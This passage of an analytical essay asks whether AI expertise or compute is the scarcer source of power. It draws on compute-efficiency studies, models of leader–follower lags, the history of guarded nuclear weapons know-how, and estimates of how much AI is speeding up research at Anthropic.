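Because the closed models were a weak point, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 estimates. The best model at the end of the period was then DeepSeek V3, with a score of 73.2 per cent, and compute still contributed 1.5 in log-odds, most of the improvement since Llama 2. (Their table gives the total improvement as 2.5, but the two scores imply 1.8.) This check doesn't remove the problem with active parameters. If V3 used 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, its compute was only four times that of Llama 2 70B, which at the study's rate would explain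 about a quarter of the improvement. Correcting every such model would also change the rate, so a quarter is only a rough figure, though still far from 80 per cent.

The choice of starting point also inflates the growth in compute. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than Llama 2, in March 2023, within the earliest period. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute for a single model grew about threefold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The 5,000-fold increase starts from a model that was not at the frontier and ends with one whose compute the study probably overstates.

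The regression is another source of uncertainty. Among the larger models of the major developers, which are the closest to the frontier, tenfold compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds. A model that scores 50 per cent would then reach 61 per cent with tenfold compute, instead of 69. Shared progress would be worth about 50 times the compute, with a wide margin of error, instead of 7.5. Larger models perform better in every version of the analysis, so the general conclusion about compute is sound, but the figure of 80 to 90 per cent depends on estimates that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

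### What one test and one equation leave out

MMLU-Pro mostly tests knowledge, which tends to improve with model size. Mertens and colleagues repeated their work on a set of hard mathematics problems and got broadly similar results, but the developers' own techniques mattered somewhat more and the spread between models of the same company rose to 186-fold. DeepSeek also caught up with OpenAI fastest in mathematics. Neither test involves working as an agent for hours, which companies competed over in 2026.

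The term ν cannot show whether a developer's advantage comes from a better training method, cleaner data, more careful engineers or a stronger model whose outputs it can train on. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, for example, by cutting down one of its larger models and training what remained on the larger model's outputs. The study's figures imply that Minitron was trained on only about 100 billion tokens, so its compute figure is tiny and leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Some of what looks like know-how in small models is therefore compute used earlier to train larger ones.

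The researchers left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they could not measure the compute that such models use while answering. When these models are included, progress at the frontier depends less on compute, though compute remains the largest factor. Reasoning has since considerably changed the relationship between training compute and performance. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Epoch AI estimates that the post-training used for reasoning models lets a developer match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a laboratory that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training gets the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training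 and $2 million on post-training.

One method replaced $180 million of compute, which suggests that know-how can substitute for computing power, but the estimate covers only the final run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also expected laboratories to return to larger runs once they had learned to do the new post-training at scale. The company with the most chips can also use a method that saves compute, and then use the spare chips for its next experiment.

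Another limit of the frontier comparison is that it only explains why the best model of 2025 was better than the best model of 2023, after all the leading companies had added compute. Two laboratories with similar numbers of chips in the same month may differ mainly in know-how, and a small advantage in method could decide which is first.

### Why copying may not close a tenfold gap

Chinese developers face a much larger difference in compute than that. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI asked whether better use of compute could make up for a gap of this size. It concluded that this depends on whether an improvement helps the follower more than the leader. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 10. If both adopt a method that triples what each unit can do, the leader has the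 equivalent of 300 and the follower 30, so the gap is still tenfold. Only an improvement that the leader cannot also use will narrow it.

Epoch AI doubts that followers invent faster than leaders. Testing whether a method works at scale takes a lot of compute, and some inventions, including the transformer, bring larger gains the more compute a developer has. The transformer, the research on how models improve with scale, and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. Followers might still invent better methods, because a laboratory short of chips has reason to economise and take risks on unusual designs, while a leader preparing a very expensive run may prefer a method it trusts.

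Copying the leader is easier, but the leader also copies its followers by reading their papers, studying their open models and hiring their researchers. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, much faster than any Chinese company. It also cites an economic study in which a company's market value rose by 2 to 3 per cent when others in the same line of work increased their research by 10 per cent. This benefit is real, but nowhere near enough to replace ten times the compute.

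Distillation is the one technique that clearly favours the follower, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI thinks it makes a tenfold gap several times smaller without closing it, and a leader can limit the effect by keeping its best models to itself. Epoch AI does not rule out a breakthrough by a company with little compute. But it tentatively attributes the fairly steady gap between American and Chinese models to a fairly steady gap in compute, which it thinks is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. American companies' huge new data centres could even widen the compute gap. Tang Jie, a senior figure at Zhipu, has said the gap between the two countries' AI may already be growing.

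### The case for "meek" models

Overtaking the leader is harder for a follower than reaching a useful level and stopping. Neil Thompson, a co-author of the 809-model study, has also studied the easier task with Gundlach and Lynch. Their 2025 paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compares a leader whose spending grows every year with a "meek" developer who always has $1,000 for a training run.

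The small developer improves without spending more. Each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation, and better algorithms make that computation 2.8 times as effective, so the effective compute from $1,000 grows about 3.9-fold. The leader benefits from the same progress and also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold.

Both developers have diminishing returns. The researchers measure performance by loss, a model's average error in predicting text, where lower is better. Loss falls as compute rises according to

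loss = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. Halving the rest of the loss takes roughly 90 times more compute. If m is the small developer's effective compute and s is the leader's, the gap in loss is 1070 × (m^−0.155 − s^−0.155). Starting both developers at $1,000 gives these results.

| Years after the start | Leader's spending on one run | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
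| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | Over $100 trillion | 0.01 |

The gap is widest after a little more than three years and then shrinks, although the leader's compute advantage keeps growing. With an older estimate of how loss falls, the peak comes after about ten years. The last row is purely hypothetical, since $100 trillion is about the world's annual output. In practice the leader would have to slow down long before then, but Gundlach and colleagues found that a halt after five years barely changes the gap in their model.

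The model assumes that no important method stays secret, so the small developer gets all the field's progress in algorithms. The 809-model study suggests that some methods do stay secret. Secrecy would slow the small developer, but the gap in loss would eventually close as long as some progress still reached everyone. The evidence so far is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap commercial models were rapidly approaching the best ones on MMLU-Pro, but that the gap between open models of a fixed size and the best models was steady or growing. Cheap models sold by a large company may also owe their quality to that company's expensive ones.

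The researchers themselves had doubts about reinforcement learning, in which a model can go beyond imitating human text, and about competition, in which a tiny difference in skill can decide who wins. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a sequel that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also worked on, addresses these doubts. It proves that the gap must eventually close on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score. On a measure without a limit, the gap may last forever, depending on how fast the measure grows with compute.

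Both kinds of measure can describe the same pair of models. Suppose one model makes a mistake on 1 per cent of the steps in a task and a stronger model on 0.1 per cent. On a task of ten steps they succeed about 90 and 99 per cent of the time, and further progress can only bring both closer to 100. But the longest task that the weaker model can finish half the time has 69 steps, while the stronger model can manage 693. If both error rates keep falling, the weaker model will soon manage 693 steps, but by then the stronger one will manage many more.

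Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so owning a supercomputer gives no useful advantage against a human player. But a supercomputer is still more likely to win against the smartphone. Fogelson and colleagues expect AI to develop unevenly, with some abilities spreading to nearly everyone and others staying with a few wealthy owners of compute. A clinic would then get reliable summaries of patients' records cheaply, whoever leads the field. The strongest model would still have the advantage in contests for contracts, markets or military advantage, which matter more to a group that hopes to rule.

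### Is skill or compute harder to obtain?

Under Galbraith's principle, power goes to whichever factor is hardest to obtain or replace. If that factor is compute, the experts fail the third condition for a lasting class, because their know-how is useful only with machines that others own. Mertens and colleagues think a company or country is unlikely to stay ahead without better access to compute than its rivals.

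In 2024, OpenAI had some of the most sought-after researchers in the world but depended on another company for computing power. It owned no significant amount of AI compute and, according to Epoch AI, rented all it used, in data centres that belonged to Microsoft. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on Microsoft's supercomputers. Fortune (2025) reported that subscribers who paid $200 a month got the model first and others had to wait until the following week because OpenAI did not have enough computing capacity.

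The usual objection is that top researchers are scarce too, since companies would not offer hundreds of millions of dollars for people they could easily replace. Compute can also produce disappointing results without skill. Meta had plenty of chips when Llama 4 fell behind, and Epoch AI notes that Behemoth, the largest model of that generation, did not clearly beat rivals' best models. The 41-fold spread within companies also supports the objection, because if a good decision can make the same chips many times more productive, someone who reliably makes such decisions is worth a great deal.

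The value of a researcher's skill depends on how much compute the employer has. One researcher was reportedly offered $250 million over four years, or $62.5 million a year. A laboratory that spends $5 billion a year on compute for research, as OpenAI did in 2024, would recover that sum if the researcher made its compute 1.25 per cent more productive. At a university with $5 million of compute, the same improvement would be worth $62,500. High pay is therefore good evidence that the skill is scarce but not that it gives independent power, because most of its value comes from the employer's machines.

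xAI's experience suggests that someone with enough money can buy both know-how and computing power. Musk founded the company in 2023, and by February 2025 it had trained Grok-3, using about seven times the compute of GPT-4.5 by Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI thinks Grok-3 was probably inefficient for its size, so xAI seems to have made up for some lack of know-how with more chips. Researchers who start a company can also raise money quickly, but they still depend on someone else for chips.

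Bargaining power probably varies a lot among the experts. OpenAI and Anthropic have roughly doubled their research staff each year, so most of their researchers must be replaceable at some price. A few dozen people may not be, and an employer that lost all of them at once might still have its chips but nobody who knew which experiments to run on them. Those people can ask for extraordinary terms for as long as they are hard to replace. To become independent of their suppliers of computing power, they would need to own or control the data centres. Burnham would then have counted them among the people who control access to the instruments of production, regardless of what they knew about training models.

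## Nuclear weapons design as an earlier case of guarded know-how

Nuclear weapons designers, like AI researchers who depend on other people's data centres, need facilities they don't own. Since the 1940s, governments have guarded the know-how for building nuclear weapons, and the people who have it work with materials, factories and test sites that belong to the state. The nuclear record covers more than eighty years, while the evidence on how fast AI methods spread covers only a few. It is therefore long enough to show what happens to guarded know-how over decades and whether its holders came to rule.

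### What published physics left out

In 1942 some leading physicists thought an atomic bomb would be easy to build once somebody had made enough plutonium or enriched uranium, the materials that sustain its chain reaction. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, because the work would be too simple. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, wrote that three experienced men and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000.

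MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that bomb design depends on tacit knowledge. A revised version, published as a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, describes how lectures to new recruits at Los Alamos in April 1943 already contained the basic idea of the bomb. Most of the remaining work was practical. In 1944, for example, the laboratory found that plutonium from reactors would start its chain reaction too early in the planned design. The alternative was to crush the plutonium inwards with explosives, which had to be far more precise than any the army or industry had needed before.

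MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories about how they worked, without asking for secrets. By then, designers used computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, but these were still approximations. The designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the energy a test released was within 25 per cent of it. One designer had tried to write down everything he knew in a classified textbook and given up. New designers needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully, mostly by working beside senior colleagues. Estimates of the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy.

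From this MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could, in a limited sense, be uninvented. If design stopped for perhaps two generations, the people with the skill would die without successors. Diagrams and instructions would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of the rest. There was an early sign of this danger during a three-year halt to testing that began in 1958, when some senior staff left and others came to trust their computer programs more. When testing resumed, the laboratories found that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons.

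No country has stopped designing nuclear weapons for two generations and then tried to start again, so nobody has tested the claim. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* (2005) reported that the last new American weapon had entered the arsenal in 1987 and that designers had become rare. The United States stopped explosive tests in 1992 and turned to supercomputers and smaller experiments. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* says this work also helped the laboratories train new scientists. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) lists the loss of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

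MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that their witnesses had an interest in calling judgement essential, since most designers opposed a test ban and could argue that their judgement depended on testing. But the minority who favoured a ban also thought judgement essential, as did the computer specialists. A better objection is that these designers worked on compact, highly refined weapons, and a cruder bomb may need less skill. In the 1960s, in the Nth Country Experiment, the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* reports that they produced a credible design. They did not have to build it, however, and building had taken most of the effort at Los Alamos.

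### Britain, 1947 to 1952

British scientists helped start the American atomic bomb project and worked on it during the war, more than twenty of them at Los Alamos. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the cooperation. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided that Britain would build its own bomb, and its scientists set out to copy the plutonium bomb the Americans had dropped on Nagasaki.

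The British programme started with advantages that few later programmes had. Its Los Alamos veterans had left their papers behind, but they wrote a working manual from memory. Klaus Fuchs was the most useful contributor. He remembered the work well because he had been collecting the same information for the Soviet Union.

The British team still had to redo much of the work. Nobody on the team knew how to make a container that molten plutonium would not attack. They had to repeat experiments because the detailed results were still in New Mexico. The explosive charges shrank unevenly as they set, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. They also changed the design twice, partly because the British thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a fully assembled weapon.

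A 1944 plan had assumed a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by early 1952 the British programme had more than 5,000 staff outside its industrial workforce, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon. Britain tested its bomb off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952. It had taken five years to copy a bomb that the United States had developed in about three.

Lost skill was only one cause of Britain's delay. Other government departments were slow to release skilled staff, and Britain had less money for making plutonium. The Soviet Union also set out to copy the Nagasaki bomb, using the description Fuchs had supplied, and had no veterans of Los Alamos. It finished in four years because Stalin gave the project enormous priority. Experienced people help, but a government can make up for their absence by spending enough.

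### Pakistan and the Dutch centrifuge

Pakistan obtained its know-how through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who went to work in 1972 for a Dutch engineering company that developed centrifuges for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German uranium company. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. A centrifuge spins uranium as a gas, so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall. Each machine separates only a little, so a plant needs thousands of them, all running at very high speed without breaking.

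Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, worked on centrifuges while the Soviet Union detained him after the Second World War. After he returned to the West in 1956, he rebuilt the centrifuge from memory.

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device, and Khan offered his help to Pakistan's government. Frits Veerman, a technician who worked with Khan, saw secret material at Khan's home and warned the company, but Veerman lost his own job. Khan left the Netherlands in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which companies supplied the parts. In July 1976 Pakistan set up a laboratory at Kahuta to build the centrifuges.

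Khan's drawings saved Pakistan years of research, but his staff still had to buy components abroad, often in secret, build the plant, and learn to make the centrifuges run reliably. His laboratory first enriched uranium in 1978, and Pakistan could probably have built a bomb by the mid-1980s. It first tested one in May 1998.

The centrifuges provided only the material for a bomb. According to American officials whom MacKenzie and Spinardi cite, China also gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb it had tested in 1966. Pakistan still needed several years to master the part that crushes the core. With working designs for both the centrifuge and the bomb, Pakistan took about ten years to build a weapon, whereas DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics in four months without OpenAI's method or model.

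### What kept the circle small

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, more than eighty years after the first test. The table gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's approximate dates for seven programmes. South Africa, which later gave up its weapons, built its first bomb without a confirmed test, so its date is when the bomb was built.

| Country | Start | First bomb | Years | Outside help with the design |
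|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | British scientists |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Fuchs's diagram and description |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Veterans of Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Shredded Soviet notes that were still legible |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Uncertain |

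These times include making the fissile material, so they do not show how long design alone would have taken. Livermore comes closer to a test of know-how alone, because when it opened in September 1952 it had access to American fissile material and its cleared staff could read Los Alamos's files. Its first three tests failed or fell far short, and it had no success until March 1955. But Livermore had deliberately tried new designs instead of copying old ones, which was bound to be harder.

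MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the main barrier has been control of fissile material. The workforce building the American plutonium plant at Hanford peaked at 45,000. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives a partial list of what else a country needs, including physicists, chemists, processing plants, money, institutions that can manage a huge project, and somewhere to test the result. Iraq had money and bought much of the equipment, but after about fifteen years it still had no bomb in 1991. Israel had bombed its reactor, and inspectors later found that the programme lacked skilled people.

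Secrecy worked less well than control of materials. In 1945 the American government published a history of the Manhattan Project that explained the principles of the bomb. In 1979 it went to court to stop a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, and lost. The case drew attention to the subject, and a student then found a secret report on the hydrogen bomb that officials had mistakenly put in the public part of the Los Alamos library. Each new success also showed others that a bomb was possible, much as o1 did for reasoning models. Britain's test in 1952 helped persuade French politicians that countries other than the superpowers could have a bomb.

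Treaties also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear plants. Many of them, including Germany and Japan, could probably build a bomb. The number of nuclear states is therefore small partly because countries chose not to build weapons, whereas governments and companies are trying to catch up in AI.

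### Whether the designers gained power

The designers met several conditions for a closed class of experts. They were few, they took years to train, and the law kept others out. Scientists also influenced some of the most important decisions of the period. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, wrote a memorandum that helped convince the British government that a bomb was feasible.

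But the physicists could not make the decisions themselves. They disagreed, and the government chose which of them to follow. After the war Oppenheimer chaired the committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. In 1949 the committee opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman ordered one in January 1950. Teller, who had argued for the hydrogen bomb, got a second laboratory, Livermore, in 1952.

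In December 1953 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Oppenheimer that he had lost his clearance to see secret material. Oppenheimer appealed, and a three-member board heard the case from 12 April 1954. It found him loyal but voted 2 to 1 against him. On 29 June the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) denied him access by 4 votes to 1. The majority found "fundamental defects in his 'character'" (quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*) and said that disloyalty was only one possible reason to exclude someone. The one vote in his favour came from the commission's physicist, Smyth (1954), whose *Dissenting Opinion of Henry de Wolf Smyth* called him completely loyal and no security risk.

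Writers have disagreed ever since about why he lost:

- His own conduct. Time called Oppenheimer the most effective witness against himself in 1954, because he admitted that he had lied to security officers about an approach from a friend with communist sympathies.
- The hydrogen bomb. Another article of that year, also called *The Oppenheimer Case*, estimated that the quarrel over policy took up about two thirds of the transcript.
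- Strauss. Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's biography *American Prometheus*, as Klein summarises it, describes a personal campaign in which Strauss spread damaging stories and turned President Eisenhower against him.
- An unfair hearing. McMillan's *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2018) stresses the government's illegal acts, including an FBI wiretap on Oppenheimer's lawyer. Los Alamos National Laboratory adds that the lawyer never received clearance to read the classified evidence.
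- The fears of the time. Polenberg, who edited the transcript, treats the case as a product of Cold War anxiety.

These explanations overlap, and the evidence for the illegal wiretap is strong. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US energy secretary voided the decision because the process was flawed. Whichever explanation is right, officials were able to bar the most famous weapons scientist in the country from secrets that his own laboratory had produced. Other scientists could replace him, and he could not legally take his skill to another employer.

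Khan gained much more personal power than Oppenheimer. Pakistan treated him as a national hero and named the Kahuta laboratory after him. He also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Even with buyers abroad, he still depended on the Pakistani state. After he confessed on television in 2004, the government pardoned him but kept him under house arrest for five years.

Designers have kept some authority within their own subject. MacKenzie and Spinardi observe that people have argued fiercely about the morality of nuclear weapons but have seldom doubted the designers' technical judgement. Senior managers at Livermore and Los Alamos told a writer for the Institute for Advanced Study that confidence in the arsenal ultimately depends on that judgement. Designers therefore strongly influence assessments of whether a weapon will work, but presidents decide whether to build, test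 or use it. The United States stopped testing even though most designers wanted to continue.

Nuclear weapons designers also depended on governments because their skill needed practice, which required plutonium and a test site that only governments had. In Burnham's terms, the state controlled access to the instruments of production, so restricting the know-how did not put the designers in charge. This is one case, but it involved some of the most valuable secrets in the world.

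### Where AI differs

Private companies, not governments, own frontier AI. British bomb designers received civil service salaries, and an American who left Los Alamos could not lawfully start a rival, but the AI researcher David Silver could leave DeepMind and found a company. AI experts therefore have more bargaining power than nuclear designers had, and some may become owners of AI companies. They would lose much of that power if the companies adopted RAND's strictest security levels.

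AI also has a mass market, whereas nuclear weapons designers worked for a single customer, their government. Sales to millions of people can pay for data centres, so a successful AI company may depend less on its government than Los Alamos did. The income belongs to the company, so it strengthens the owners first, and the experts only to the extent that they hold shares. Selling to the public also exposes a model to distillation, in which others train their own model on its outputs. Weapons designers did not face a similar risk because bombs were not sold to the public.

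The largest difference is that software is easy to copy. MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that copying a computer program is much easier than writing it, whereas people who re-create a lost skill may have to work as hard as those who first acquired it. Pakistan needed years to turn a proven bomb design into a weapon, while anyone with enough chips could run Kimi K3 soon after downloading it. The nuclear record is therefore a poor guide to how fast a finished model spreads, but a better guide to how hard it is to learn to build the next one.

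## Whether a lead of months lasts when AI does the research

Unlike a nuclear bomb, an AI model can help its makers build a better one, so past lags may be a poor guide to future ones. A laboratory that leads by four months today has a better product than its rivals for about four months. If AI systems did most of its research, it could use that time to move further ahead, and a rival that copied its latest public model would still be behind.

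### Why a short lead might be enough

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that this need not happen if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if research runs short of chips or data. But they think that if progress did speed up sharply, a small difference in technical skill between companies could lead to a large difference in power.

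They also suggest that very fast change might give political elites a temporary burst of power, which the elites could use to capture institutions. The power could then outlast the lead. A company that wrote its own regulations or became a government's only supplier while ahead might keep those gains after a rival matched its model.

Buck, who put the insiders' advantage at about two and a half months, makes a similar point about information. During a rapid acceleration, far more progress would happen in two months than does now, so an outsider that far behind might find that much of their research no longer mattered. Public debate might also come too late to change a laboratory's decisions.

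In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan considers a scenario in which 18 months pass between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The 18-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. By the end of that period, AI makes research ten times as fast for the same compute. By Gan's formula, the leader covers about 4 per cent of the distance in the first three months and half of it in the last three, so a three-month lag that would be trivial at the beginning would be enormous at the end.

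Experience so far suggests that a lead would not last, since secrecy did not stop DeepSeek from matching o1 in mathematics within months. But o1 was built when AI did little to speed up its developers' work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, even in February 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI made software engineers faster.

### A simplified model of a follower

In Gan's model, the follower does its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month by learning from the leader. Gan calls this learning "diffusion", and it could come through papers, new recruits, distillation and open weights.

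In Gan's full model, research on both sides speeds up as models improve and computing power grows. The version below is a simplification that holds every rate constant. Let a be the leader's pace, b the pace of the follower's own research and d the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. Then

change in the gap each month = a − b − d × gap

The gap stops changing when it reaches

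gap = (a − b) ÷ d

One unit is the progress the leader makes in a month today, so a = 1. If b = 0.6 and d = 0.1, the gap settles at 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4 units, or four months of the leader's progress. At that distance the follower gains 0.6 units a month from its own research and 0.4 from the leader, so it moves as fast as the leader. These values are illustrative, though they produce a lag close to the one Epoch AI measured for open-weight models in early 2026. The table shows what happens when the rates change.

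| Case | a | b | d | Gap in units | Lag in months, at the leader's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |
| Only the leader's pace triples | 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 24 | 8 |
| Both paces triple | 3 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 12 | 4 |
| Only the leader's pace triples, and d halves | 3 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 48 | 16 |
| Only the leader's pace triples, and d doubles | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 12 | 4 |

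If both paces triple, the lag is still four months, but each month contains three times as much progress, so a country whose defences depend on the follower's model would be three times as far behind. With d at 0.1, the lag can never settle at more than ten months, however fast the leader becomes, because the follower learns more each month as the gap widens. An organisation that does no research of its own (b = 0) already has a ten-month lag, so a faster leader would widen the gap in proportion without lengthening the lag.

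The lag can also shrink at first while the gap is growing, so people who watched only the lag would think the follower was catching up. Suppose the leader's pace suddenly triples and the follower's own research does not speed up. After three months the gap has more than doubled, from 4 units to 9.2. But the follower has nearly reached the level the leader was at when it sped up three months earlier, so its lag has fallen from 4 months to 3.2. The lag is back to 4 months after about five months, and it reaches 6 months after a year.

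The model probably overstates how well the follower would do. At a gap of 24 units, the follower learns 2.4 units a month from the leader, six times as much as at the start. A real laboratory would need enough staff and chips to absorb all of that.

Learning from the leader cannot put a follower in front, because there is nothing left to learn once the gap closes. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would catch up in

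T = ln(1 + d × gap ÷ b) ÷ d

months. For a gap of 4 units that is 5.1 months, and for a gap of 24 units it is 16.1. The last part of the catch-up is slow because it depends almost entirely on the follower's own research.

Gan's calibration uses two numbers from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a follower is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. To fit them, the follower must close 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and get 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader. Gan calls the results illustrative. In a simpler calculation with the same 12 months, the share that comes from the leader ranges from 58 per cent for an eight-month lag to 94 per cent for a four-month lag.

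### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

In the simplified model, a lead grows if AI speeds up the leader's research more than the follower's. The most detailed evidence on any leader concerns Anthropic. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "led" that share of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The figure does not show how much faster the research went. If Claude had done a quarter of the work instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, the research would have gone about a third faster. But Claude also helps with the work that people lead, so the speed-up could be larger.

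Anthropic also published a risk report in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version put the central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models and employs Cunningham, published newer evidence on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also judged that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly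 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The next table collects the published estimates. Four come from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), one from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and one from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Reported by |
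|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on releasing Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times | thezvi |
| Anthropic, on releasing Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | Infobae |
| METR, from Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Infobae |
| METR, from the index with all developers' models | 1.4 times | Bot Mutiny |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | Infobae |
| Anthropic staff, on their own work | Up to 12 times | Infobae |

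The staff figure comes from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a company does not speed up as much as its individual workers do. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive.

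METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On that guess, if the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its old level. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Improved methods may also explain the speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress had sped up on three of four measures, seemingly because of reasoning models. The cause affects how long a lead lasts. Rivals copied reasoning models within months, so a speed-up of that kind soon reaches them, but one that depends on a company's private AI systems may not.

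The estimate that includes all developers, 1.4 times, might mean that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals, but METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR examined only Anthropic, so its report doesn't show how fast rivals are accelerating. In the simplified model, the gap would settle at 14 units, or seven months, if only the leader had doubled its pace, and at 8 units, or four months, if the follower had too.

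### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

In the simplified model, the gap levels off only because the leader's pace rises and then stays constant. If each improvement sped up the search for the next, the leader's pace would keep rising and the gap would keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would speed up even if the company added no people or chips.

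They estimate how much a better model must speed up research for the process to sustain itself. In recent years, research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled annually, so tripling the effort seems to triple the efficiency. Tripling the efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 7 points. The process therefore sustains itself if a model that is 7 points better makes research about three times as productive, or roughly 15 per cent more productive per point, compounded.

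They then estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of February 2025. In a survey for the release of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. The gain would have had to be more than ninefold to meet the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, so the true gain was probably even further below the threshold. But they think the gain per point is rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their inputs are rough. For example, they set aside OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than they assumed, each improvement takes more effort and the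 threshold is higher.

METR's twofold speed-up does not contradict this result. Progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, as *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, and it can begin to feed on itself before anyone sees it accelerate. A company's pace could therefore double and then level off, which would lengthen its lead without making it permanent.

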